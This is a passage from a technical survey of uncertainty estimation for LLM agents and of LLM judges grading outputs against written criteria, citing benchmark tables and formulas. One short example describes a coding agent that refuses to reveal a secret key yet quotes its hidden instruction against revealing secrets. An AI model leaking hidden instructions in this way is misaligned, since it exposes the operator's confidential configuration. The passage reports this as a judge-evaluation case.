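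Throughout the run, both models understated how often their individual steps succeeded, slightly more so towards the end, while they grew overconfident about the whole task. A correction for one kind of confidence would therefore not fix the other.

Recalibration has the same limits here as in the ten-task example at the start. For Llama, it reduced the pooled ECE from 0.65 to less than 0.001, but only by changing nearly every forecast to 11%. The AUROC afterwards was 0.50.

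### Passing uncertainty from step to step

Propagation methods replace the plain product with a rule for how uncertainty at one step affects the rest of the run. SAUP (2025) gives more weight to steps where the situation looks risky. Bouchard and Chauhan describe its score as

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (W_n U_n)^2},$$

where $U_n$ is the uncertainty of step $n$ and $W_n$ its weight. The weight can depend on how far the run has drifted from the original task and how poorly an action matches what came back. Squaring makes a single bad step count for more. With equal weights of 1, nine steps at 0.1 and one at 0.9 give 0.30, compared with a plain average of 0.18.

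UProp (2025) separates the uncertainty of the current decision from the uncertainty that it inherits from earlier ones. It samples alternative paths and measures how much the distribution of actions shifts between them. Lin and colleagues write the total as a sum of mutual information terms, one for each step:

$$I(\theta; a_{1:T} \mid s_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\theta; a_t \mid h_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for what the model doesn't know. Each term is conditional on the history, so the sum does not assume independent steps. It also shows which decisions contribute most.

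*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RUPA, which represents a run as a graph instead of assuming that each step depends mainly on the one before it. The nodes are messages, actions and tool results, and links connect the current step to earlier ones that it repeats, extends or reacts to, within a window of five. The score for a step adds the uncertainty inherited through these links to the step's own. A link to an action that the agent is repeating has a default weight of 0.95, compared with 0.35 for a link to the preceding step. Each further step back reduces a link's weight by 20%. An agent that keeps sending the same failing query therefore accumulates uncertainty, even if it writes each query with high token probability.

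The table shows AUROC values from Ma and colleagues, averaged over *τ²-Bench*, Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and GAIA (research questions that require tools).

| Model | Token entropy | SAUP | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
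| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

SAUP and UProp improve on token entropy for every model, though by less than 0.01 for MiniMax-M2.7. RUPA has the highest average for every model, beating the next-best method (sometimes one called Tracer) by 0.010 to 0.048. In Ma and colleagues' own results, another method scores higher than RUPA in 4 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, although they write that RUPA is best on all benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-120B on *τ²-Bench*, for example, UProp reached 0.716 and RUPA only 0.577.

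The choice of model matters much more than the choice of method. Plain entropy works far better on Gemma 4 31B than any propagation method does on GPT-OSS-120B. The graph seems to help somewhat, since replacing it with random links lowered RUPA's AUROC for MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.718 to 0.681.

A modest gain in AUROC can still help an agent while it works. Ma and colleagues sampled several possible actions at each step and took the one with the lowest uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2, using RUPA instead of random choice raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 10.5% to 21.3% and MiniMax-M2.7's from 22.5% to 27.0%. With Qwen3.5-27B, entropy reached 14.1% and SAUP reached 15.0%.

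Bouchard and Chauhan had less success with weights in the style of SAUP. Their best version averaged an AUROC of 0.43 on *τ²-Bench*, compared with 0.53 for the sequence probability of the last turn alone. They stress that this isn't a test of SAUP itself, which uses separate records of the agent's thoughts and, in its trained form, labels for the situation at each step. Their runs had neither. Anyone using the method would need to collect that data or accept a weaker substitute.

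### A calibrator trained on whole runs

One can also learn from labelled runs which patterns precede failure, instead of designing a propagation rule. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* reduces the token probabilities of a run to 48 numbers that describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the beginning and end, and how long the run and its steps were. A logistic regression turns these numbers into a confidence score for the run, using the same formula as a simple probe on hidden states.

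The method is deliberately simple because labelled runs are expensive. When trained on 100 to 400 runs, it had lower and more consistent errors than neural networks that read the raw sequence of probabilities. A version that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero usually did best. The weights show which signals the score relies on, such as high uncertainty in the first steps.

The table compares this version with the average token probability over the whole run, after temperature scaling. SimpleQA contains factual questions, while GPQA and HLE contain very hard academic ones. The agents could write and run code to answer them.

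| | ECE, token probability | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.077 | 0.068 | 0.691 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.643 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.433 | 0.031 | 0.570 | 0.644 |

The AUROC gains of 0.06 to 0.07 are the best evidence that the shape of a run carries information beyond its average. The logistic regression probably achieved its large drop in ECE on HLE simply by learning that most runs fail. Temperature scaling can't lower a confidence from above 0.5 to below 0.5, so it can't match a success rate well below that. The regression's Brier score on HLE was 0.09, the same score a constant forecast of 10% would get if a tenth of the runs succeeded.

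Trained scores often transfer poorly, but *Agentic Confidence Calibration* reports that its calibrators work across domains, and that a general version trained on several other datasets had the lowest ECE on GAIA. However, most of its eight benchmarks consist of short-answer questions, and none involves a customer who can change the task halfway through.

RUPA and this calibrator both need token probabilities for every step, so neither can be used with many of the strongest models. The calibrator also needs runs with known outcomes. An airline can check its database to see whether a run succeeded, but a company whose agents write market reports has no such check.

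## Open-ended answers without a single correct label

Estimating the probability that an open-ended answer is correct requires first choosing what "correct" means. Suppose an agent writes a market report, which has no database entry to compare it with. The report contains 40 factual statements, each with a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. If "correct" means that every statement is right, the report has a 45% chance of being correct ($0.98^{40}$). If it means that at least 90% of the statements are right, the chance is 99.9%. Neither definition covers whether the report left out the main competitor or gives good advice.

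### Splitting an answer into claims

An open-ended answer has no single correct label, but it can be split into short factual claims that are each right or wrong and can be scored separately. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out that most existing uncertainty estimation methods can't be applied directly to these claims. If a model writes the same report ten times, a given claim may appear in a different place, in different words or not at all.

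*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that use only the model's text. All of them split the answer into claims or sentences, score each one, and combine the scores if the user wants one number for the whole answer. The simplest method applies the consistency check for whole answers to each claim. It samples more answers to the same prompt, uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that each one implies the claim, and averages these probabilities. More complex methods also split the extra answers and match each claim to its closest counterpart, or link claims and answers in a graph and measure how central each claim is. Another group turns each claim into a question, has the model answer it several times, and checks whether the answers agree. With 30 claims and six answers to each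 question, that takes 180 extra answers.

The simple score performed as well as the complex ones or better, and scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. Removing low-scoring claims also made long answers considerably more factual.

When other answers omit a claim, its score depends on how support is measured. Suppose ten other biographies of a scientist are checked for a birth year, and four confirm it, one contradicts it and five omit it. Averaging the probability of entailment counts the omissions like contradictions and gives about 0.4. Averaging one minus the probability of contradiction, another common choice, counts them like confirmations and gives about 0.9. A true but obscure detail can therefore score low or high depending on the measure.

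Claims can also be partly right. *IUQ* (2026) gives the example of a model that returns "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan" as a single claim. If the year is right and the city is wrong, the claim must be split again. The share of correct claims in an answer therefore depends on how finely the splitting model divides it.

### Deleting claims to obtain a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use claim scores to filter an answer. Their method deletes doubtful claims until everything that remains is supported with a chosen probability, such as 80%. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from labelled examples and makes no assumptions about how the model works. There are four steps:

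1. Collect $n$ answers, split them into claims, and mark each claim as supported or unsupported by a reference source.
2. Score every claim. For each answer, find $r_i$, the lowest threshold that removes all its unsupported claims.
3. Sort these thresholds and choose the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user accepts. Call it $\hat{q}$.
4. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below $\hat{q}$ and join the rest into a text.

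If no two thresholds are equal, the result satisfies

$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\text{every remaining claim is supported}) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Suppose there are nine labelled answers and $\alpha = 0.2$. The formula then sets $\hat{q}$ to the eighth-lowest threshold. A new answer also has an unknown threshold that would remove all its unsupported claims. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other nine, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. It is therefore no higher than $\hat{q}$ with probability 8/10, and in those cases the filter removes every unsupported claim. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but the filter would then delete far more true claims.

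The argument depends on exchangeability: the labelled answers and the new one could swap places without changing their joint probability. Random draws from one pool of questions satisfy this, but a threshold set on reports about large listed companies has no guarantee for reports about start-ups. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average across questions and possible calibration sets. An 80% guarantee can mean 95% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled answers into random halves, the share of fully supported answers varied with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

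Making more answers free of unsupported claims means deleting content. The method scored each claim by how many of five further answers contained it. Only about 25% of GPT-4's short biographies had no unsupported claim, and raising this to about 80% meant deleting around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, a gain of about 15 percentage points required deleting a quarter of the claims, and on mathematics problems a similar gain required deleting about a tenth. When GPT-4 wrote about "John Estes", it listed four men of that name, and the filtered text kept only the blues guitarist.

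A user could accept a weaker guarantee, such as that at least 90% of the remaining claims are supported. Mohri and Hashimoto extended the method to this case but found that it saved little content.

For advice, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted the first two as supported. "The company should enter the Brazilian market" therefore counts as supported because it is subjective, even if it is bad advice. The method also scores each claim independently, so it can delete the second step of a calculation and keep the third, which may be true but no longer follows from anything in the text. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) proposes a stricter standard for reasoning that accounts for such dependence between claims.

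An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models given a reference text and found that strict targets often left little or nothing of the answer. They propose also measuring how many answers keep at least one claim, how many of those are fully supported, and how many still contain enough to answer the question. For example, if the filter empties 40 of 100 answers and 50 of the other 60 are fully supported, the usual measure gives 90%, but only 83% of the non-empty answers are fully supported.

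Chen and colleagues also found that the guarantee failed when the new questions differed from the calibration data or when the input contained distracting material. Small entailment models scored claims at least as well as LLMs did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Questions with several valid answers

Splitting an answer doesn't help when different answers are equally acceptable. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two medical questions. The first is which hormone someone with type 1 diabetes lacks. The only correct answer is insulin, so a model that gives varying answers probably doesn't know. The second is which medication to use for type 2 diabetes. Several are suitable, including metformin and sulfonylureas, so a well-informed model may name different ones each time.

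To make this precise, they compare the model's distribution over answers, $p$, with a true distribution $p^*$:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{several valid answers}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{model's error}}.$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the model's distribution matches the true one. With a single right answer $y^*$, the first term on the right is zero and the error becomes $-\log p(y^*)$. If the model gives no answer a probability above 0.5, its error is then at least $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. High entropy therefore guarantees a large error, and low entropy makes a small error likely if the model usually does well. This is why semantic entropy works on trivia.

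When a question has several valid answers, a model's entropy no longer indicates its error. Suppose a model gives three medications probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If these match the true distribution, its error is 0. If only the third is right, its error is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. The model's distribution, and so its entropy, is the same in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of $p$ alone can distinguish such cases. Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. Three models that are each certain of a different answer disagree completely, but if all three answers are equally valid, the average of their predictions is exactly right.

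For the experiments, $p^*$ was estimated from how often each answer occurs with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", this gives Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. The table shows how well each method ranked questions by the model's error across six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. MAQA\* contains questions with several answers, and AmbigQA\* contains ambiguous ones.

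| Method | TriviaQA, one answer | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Probe on hidden states (small network) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

These results are close to chance, but they concern an unusual kind of error. A model that always answers "Elsa" is right every time, yet it has a large error by this definition because it never answers "Anna". Most users want to know whether the answer they got is acceptable, not whether the model's probabilities match Wikipedia's frequencies.

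On that more practical question, the methods do worse than on trivia but keep much of their value. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one too vague to answer. They tested 16 methods on five models. They scored each method by discarding up to 75% of the answers, starting with the most doubtful, and tracking the quality of the rest. A score of 0 is equivalent to discarding answers at random, and 1 means the order was perfect.

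| Method | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Eccentricity | 0.553 | 0.415 | 0.397 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Stated confidence worsened the most as an uncertainty estimate when several answers were valid, but the effect varied by model. It remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but became much worse for Llama-3.3-70B.

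When a question has many valid answers, such as naming a French city, the model's uncertainty looks high even though any of them would be fine. Vague questions cause the opposite error. The models usually picked one meaning and answered it consistently, with lower uncertainty than for ordinary wrong answers, and they almost never asked for clarification. An agent that assumes "the Friday flight" means the morning one would look confident for the same reason. *MAQA* (2024) found a similar contrast, with AUROC falling much more on questions with several answers than on ambiguous ones.

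Lowering the threshold to allow for varied answers would let through more confident misreadings, so a system needs to detect ambiguity separately. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring how many meanings a question has instead of how much the answers vary. If each meaning leads to exactly one answer, the answers add no information about the ambiguity. They can also be misleading if the model lacks knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that error prediction improved when existing scores were combined with the output of a classifier trained to detect ambiguous questions.

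### How wrong labels distort the tests

Every AUROC depends on correctness labels, and for free text the labels usually come from an imperfect program or model. The damage depends on whether its errors are related to the confidence score. If they are unrelated, a derivation by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, simplifies to

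$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)(a + b - 1),$$

where $a$ is the share of answers labelled right that are right and $b$ the share of answers labelled wrong that are wrong. If half the answers are right and 10% of labels are flipped at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. If 90% of the answers are right, the same rate of flipped labels does more harm. Half of the answers labelled wrong are then actually right, and 0.80 becomes 0.65. In both cases the better method still comes out ahead, given enough data.

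Labelling errors that correlate with a confidence score can reverse the ranking of uncertainty methods. Many studies label answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is also correct, but its five extra words lower its score to 0.29, and the common threshold of 0.5 marks it wrong. Sequence probability, when used as the confidence score, is also lower for the longer answer, so it appears to detect an error when both the score and the label are responding to length.

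Suppose a model gives ten short answers and ten long ones, and five of each are right. A score that ranks short answers above long ones has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the labelling program marks four of the five right long answers as wrong, the answers labelled right are five short ones and one long one, and those labelled wrong are five short ones and nine long ones. Of the 84 pairs of one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong, the length score ranks 45 in the same order as the labels, ties on 34 and reverses 5, so its measured AUROC is $(45 + 17)/84 = 0.74$. With the same labels, a useful score that is unrelated to length and has a true AUROC of 0.75 would drop to 0.68, below the length score.

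Santilli and colleagues found this effect in practice. They tested eight uncertainty methods with seven sources of labels, using four models and four sets of questions. Answer length, used as an uncertainty score, did well against the methods when the labels came from word overlap or from similarity between text embeddings, but ranked last when they came from LLM judges. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers. Labels from a prompted Qwen2.5-72B and from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check consistency between texts, matched the human labels best and depended least on answer length.

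This is good evidence for using judges on short factual questions. It is weaker evidence for using them on research reports, because each question had one right answer and the judge was given it. The human-labelled answers all came from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the judge's own family, so the comparison doesn't show how well the judge grades answers from other model families. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using one model for both the confidence score and the label, since the two may share errors.

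*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) showed how much a researcher could improve a method's results by choosing a favourable source of labels. The table gives the share of comparisons on question-answering data in which a method ranked in the top three.

| Method | Average of several judges | Most favourable labels |
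|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

Their remedy is to compute the AUROC separately with each of several judges, varying both the model and the prompt, and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than ten reduced it little further. Averaging reduces the bias that comes from picking one judge, but it cannot remove a mistake that all the judges make. The table has the same limitation, because its reference column is an average of judges.

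Judges did worse on tasks where a good answer may look nothing like the reference. COLLIE, for example, asks for text that meets stated constraints, which a program can check exactly. Only the largest judges, with prompts adapted to the task, produced a ranking of the uncertainty methods at all similar to the one based on the program's checks. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore recommend exact checks, such as unit tests for code, wherever they exist, but there is no such check for a market report.

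### Do the methods only measure clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, argue that the field has made a more basic mistake by measuring uncertainty with what amounts to clustering. Semantic entropy sorts answers into clusters and measures how spread out they are. The eigenvalue score, which estimates the number of distinct meanings, uses the mathematics of spectral clustering, a way of finding groups in a network. A clustering algorithm can find tight, well-separated groups without showing that they correspond to anything real. Similarly, they argue, these scores measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are right.

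The clustering argument is accurate about semantic entropy and related measures, which do not distinguish repeated mistakes from repeated facts. But agreement can still predict correctness. Tomov and colleagues showed that the two tend to go together when a question has one right answer and the model usually does well. The argument is strongest when these conditions fail, as they often do in open-ended work.

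The argument is weaker for P(True), the model's assessment of its own answer. Chen, Da and colleagues plot a model's hidden states and find that those with high and low P(True) lie in separate regions. A perfect detector of errors could produce the same plot, because its hidden states would also differ between "true" and "false". The paper exempts token entropy and perplexity, comparisons between separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correctness labels, so its title claims more than its argument covers.

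Their evidence that methods disagree is also weaker evidence against the methods than it looks. They took the 10% of science questions that each method found most uncertain for Qwen2.5-32B. The overlap between semantic entropy and P(True), measured as shared questions divided by all questions in either group, was 0.08, so the two methods shared about 15% of their selections, compared with 10% by chance. But if the model got 40% of the questions wrong, each method could pick a different tenth and still select only questions the model got wrong. Checking whether they did requires correctness labels.

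Chen, Da and colleagues consider the objection that a good uncertainty score should report the model's confidence, even when the model is wrong. They reply that a score which faithfully reports confidence in a falsehood doesn't protect the user, and that researchers already test their scores against correctness. This reply is convincing for deployed systems, but it weakens the paper's claim that current tests mainly reward self-consistency, because AUROC rewards self-consistency only to the extent that it predicts the correctness labels.

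An average measure such as AUROC can hide which errors a method misses. A method can score 0.80 by catching many obvious errors while missing every confident one. One proposal is to keep the rate of false alarms on correct answers below 0.1% and report the share of errors caught. This is closer to what a hospital or law firm needs, but it takes a lot of data, because a test with 1,000 correct answers would allow no false alarms at that rate.

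They also want researchers to replace LLM judges by splitting answers into claims and checking each with search engines, databases or proof checkers. A proof checker can settle a formal claim without a judge, but a search engine only returns text, and a person or model must still decide whether that text supports the claim. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-nano make that decision in their tests of conformal filtering, after checking a sample of its labels against human ones. Goloburda and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark answers and to recognise requests for clarification. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled everything by hand because they had found many errors in earlier crowdsourced labels, and they stopped at 50 answers per dataset. Uncertainty researchers also rely on LLM judges where no program can check an answer and human labels cost too much.

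## How LLM judges apply written criteria, and why they spread

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade an output. The prompt contains the task, the output, the written criteria and sometimes a reference answer. The judge decides whether the output meets each criterion and usually gives a short reason. A program then combines the verdicts into a total score.

Suppose an airline grades a run of its booking agent on four criteria:

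| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the customer to the flight they asked for | +5 | met |
| Lists the details and gets an explicit yes before the change | +3 | not met |
| States the fare difference | +2 | met |
| Promises a refund that the policy does not allow | −4 | met |

The last criterion describes a mistake, so "met" means that the agent made it. *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of health advice, uses lists of this kind. Physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points for 5,000 conversations. The score of a response is the points it earned divided by the positive points available:

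$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} p_i}{\sum_{p_i > 0} p_i} = \frac{5 + 2 - 4}{5 + 3 + 2} = \frac{3}{10}.$$

A run that earns every positive point and makes no listed mistake scores 1. The worst possible score here is −0.4.

The score of 0.3 depends on weights that the airline chose, so it is not a probability. Doubling the penalty for the refund promise would lower it to −0.1, even though the agent did nothing different. One wrong verdict can also change the score a lot. If the judge overlooks the refund promise, the score rises to 0.7.

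### What goes into the prompt

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used to test judges on research reports and coding runs. For a report, the prompt contains the question, the finished report and one criterion. The judge must answer "yes" or "no" with a brief justification. It should accept different wording, but answer "no" if the report only partly covers the criterion. For a coding run, the prompt contains the list of tools and the whole run, including tool calls and any recorded reasoning. The judge returns "success" or "fail" and an explanation in a fixed format that a program can read.

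With the first prompt, a "yes" means only that the report covers the point. If the criterion is "gives the size of the Brazilian market", a judge without access to other sources may accept a wrong figure, but it can check the report's figure if the criterion includes the right one. Facts written into the criteria therefore partly serve as a reference answer.

Reference answers can make a judge much more accurate on tasks it might get wrong itself. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade answers to mathematics questions. With the ordinary prompt, it made a mistake in 14 of 20 cases. When they had it solve each problem first and then put its solution in the grading prompt as a reference, it made a mistake in 3.

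### Pairwise choices, single scores and checklists

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. This needs no scoring scale and works well for choosing between two versions of an agent. But a preference doesn't show whether either output is acceptable. For example, both agents may have booked the wrong flight. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of agents. Comparing every pair among ten agents takes 45 judgments per task, while scoring each agent separately takes ten.

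A judge can instead give each output a single score, for example from 1 to 5 for coherence. Whole numbers produce many ties, which *G-Eval* (2023) avoids by using the judge's token probabilities. Its prompt defines the quality to grade, and the model writes its own evaluation steps from that definition before applying them. The final score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability $p(s)$ that the judge gives each score $s$:

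$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s\, p(s).$$

If the judge gives 3 a probability of 0.3, 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the score is $0.9 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 3.8$ instead of 4. Like other uses of token probabilities, this method requires access to them. GPT-4 did not provide them when the paper appeared, so the researchers sampled 20 scores for each output and used the share of each score as its probability.

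A single score doesn't show why a response received it. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that "helpfulness" ratings often record whether a response seems helpful without anyone checking that it is correct. A checklist like the airline's replaces this broad question with narrower ones and makes their weights explicit. If the total looks wrong, a person can find which verdict caused it. However, a checklist requires more judging work and may leave something out. For example, if no criterion covers warning about a short connection, an agent that gives this warning gets no credit for it.

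### What judges replaced

People use both LLM judges and uncertainty estimates on outputs that nobody has checked, but the early work on judges aimed to replace human raters and metrics based on text overlap, not uncertainty estimates. El Filali and Bedar describe the judge as a proxy for human evaluation. They regard expert annotation as the best form of human evaluation, but it is too expensive and slow for a team that wants to test every change to its system.

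The established automatic metrics took little compute but were crude. ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure used for many correctness labels in uncertainty studies, gives high scores to similar wording whether or not the content is right. BERTScore compares meanings through embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), but like ROUGE-L, it needs a reference text and doesn't check facts. *G-Eval* compared its scores with existing human ratings of news summaries. The average rank correlation with those ratings was 0.51 for GPT-4 and 0.17 for ROUGE-L.

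Zheng and colleagues argued for replacing human raters with LLM judges. They collected about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of chatbot answers to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. People widely cited this result as evidence that a strong model could replace a human rater.

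This work did not need a confidence score. Its figures cover one model from 2023 and fairly short chat answers. They also measure agreement on preferences, so if two experts and a judge all prefer a confident but false answer, they count as agreeing.

### Why judges suited agents

Judges nevertheless work in several situations where confidence scores fail. They read text, so a developer can use them on a closed model without access to its token probabilities or hidden states, and can have one company's model grade another's. They also work when a question has more than one right answer. A criterion such as "names a suitable medication for type 2 diabetes" accepts every valid answer, so variety among those answers doesn't cause the problem it causes for semantic entropy.

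The judge's explanations are also useful. If a judge writes that the agent never asked for the customer's consent, the developer knows what to fix. But the explanation may not be the real cause of the verdict, so someone still has to compare it with the run. Experts can also edit the criteria. A compliance officer who finds that the judge accepts vague warnings about fees can rewrite one sentence and regrade the old runs. Correcting a probe on hidden states would take new labels and new training.

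These advantages depend on the work of experts. For *HealthBench*, 262 physicians supplied the medical knowledge in the criteria. The judge only has to recognise whether a response meets them, which is often easier than knowing what to ask for.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how widely LLM judges were used, from a survey of agent builders run between July and October 2025. It analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use, but only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation, where they could select several methods. Of those 31, 74% used human review, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rule-based checks. Since 39% used both judges and human review, about three quarters of the judge users also had people check the output.

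The paper's abstract describes the 74% as systems that depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several answers, so the results don't show which method a team relied on most. With 31 answers, the true share of judge users could be anywhere from roughly a third to two thirds. The respondents came largely from events and networks close to the researchers, and the data are more than a year old.

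The interviews that Pan and colleagues held with 20 teams explain the demand for judges better than the percentages do. Fifteen teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected outputs). One team learned of its insurance agent's mistakes only from late consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Every interviewed team that used a judge combined it with human review. In two cases, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and the team sent the low-scoring responses to experts and had people check a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Scores used this way need the same tests of calibration and discrimination as any other confidence score.

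### How often a verdict is right

Peng and colleagues tested how reliably judges apply a single criterion. Their test set, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 cases, each with an output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. Research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens, make up 1,615 of the cases, and the other 843 are coding runs, which average 49,400 tokens and have up to 180 turns. The outputs came from several models and the criteria from existing benchmarks.

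Hired annotators and an internal team labelled every case separately. They agreed on 90.4% of the cases, and the researchers resolved the rest by checking the evidence again. The work took about 500 hours, which comes to roughly $24,500 at the rate for skilled annotators in the United States, or about $10 per criterion.

The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{met criteria judged met}}{\text{all met criteria}} + \frac{\text{unmet criteria judged unmet}}{\text{all unmet criteria}}\right).$$

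Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because the coding agents met 698 of the 843 criteria, so a judge that always answered "success" would be right 83% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss. The table gives the averages over four types of criteria in each domain.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
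| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal team | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Average of both groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge on reports matches the human average, and the best judge on coding runs comes within about a point of it. But that average combines two groups that performed differently. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 beats the internal team but makes about twice as many errors as the hired annotators.

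The comparison is less exact than the decimal places imply, for two reasons. First, any label that both groups gave became the final label, so a mistake they shared counts as correct for them and as an error for any model that avoided it, which favours the people. Second, the coding cases include only 145 unmet criteria, so a score near 90 has a sampling error of about 3 points in either direction.

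Model size matters much more for judging long runs than for judging reports. Qwen3.5-9B, which a company could run on its own hardware, is within 7 points of the leader on reports but 18 points behind on coding runs. The judges had particular trouble with criteria about tool use, which can require checking every tool call in the run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1 on these criteria, compared with 87.8 on those about planning. On reports, the judges had more trouble with reasoning and factual content than with format.

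Peng and colleagues found that judges commonly either accept partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion or add requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. In one typical error, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key from a file. The agent refuses, but quotes the hidden instruction that forbids it to reveal secrets. The criterion asks whether the agent avoided quoting its hidden instructions, and the judge wrongly answers yes because the agent kept the key secret.

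How strict a judge is depends on the model and the task. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as mandatory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict. The three models' errors overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding runs. So most errors don't come from criteria that every judge gets wrong, and disagreement between two judges is a useful sign that a person should check the case.

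These results apply to well-written criteria. Before the test, the researchers removed criteria that called for a subjective preference, depended on missing information or combined several conditions. For example, "Uses the most up-to-date information" has no definite answer unless the criterion also specifies a date or source. Only about 6% of the source material was ambiguous or unverifiable, but it came from benchmarks whose creators had already reviewed it, so a company's first draft of its criteria probably contains more.

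Peng and colleagues also varied the way of judging, using six models and a fifth of the cases:

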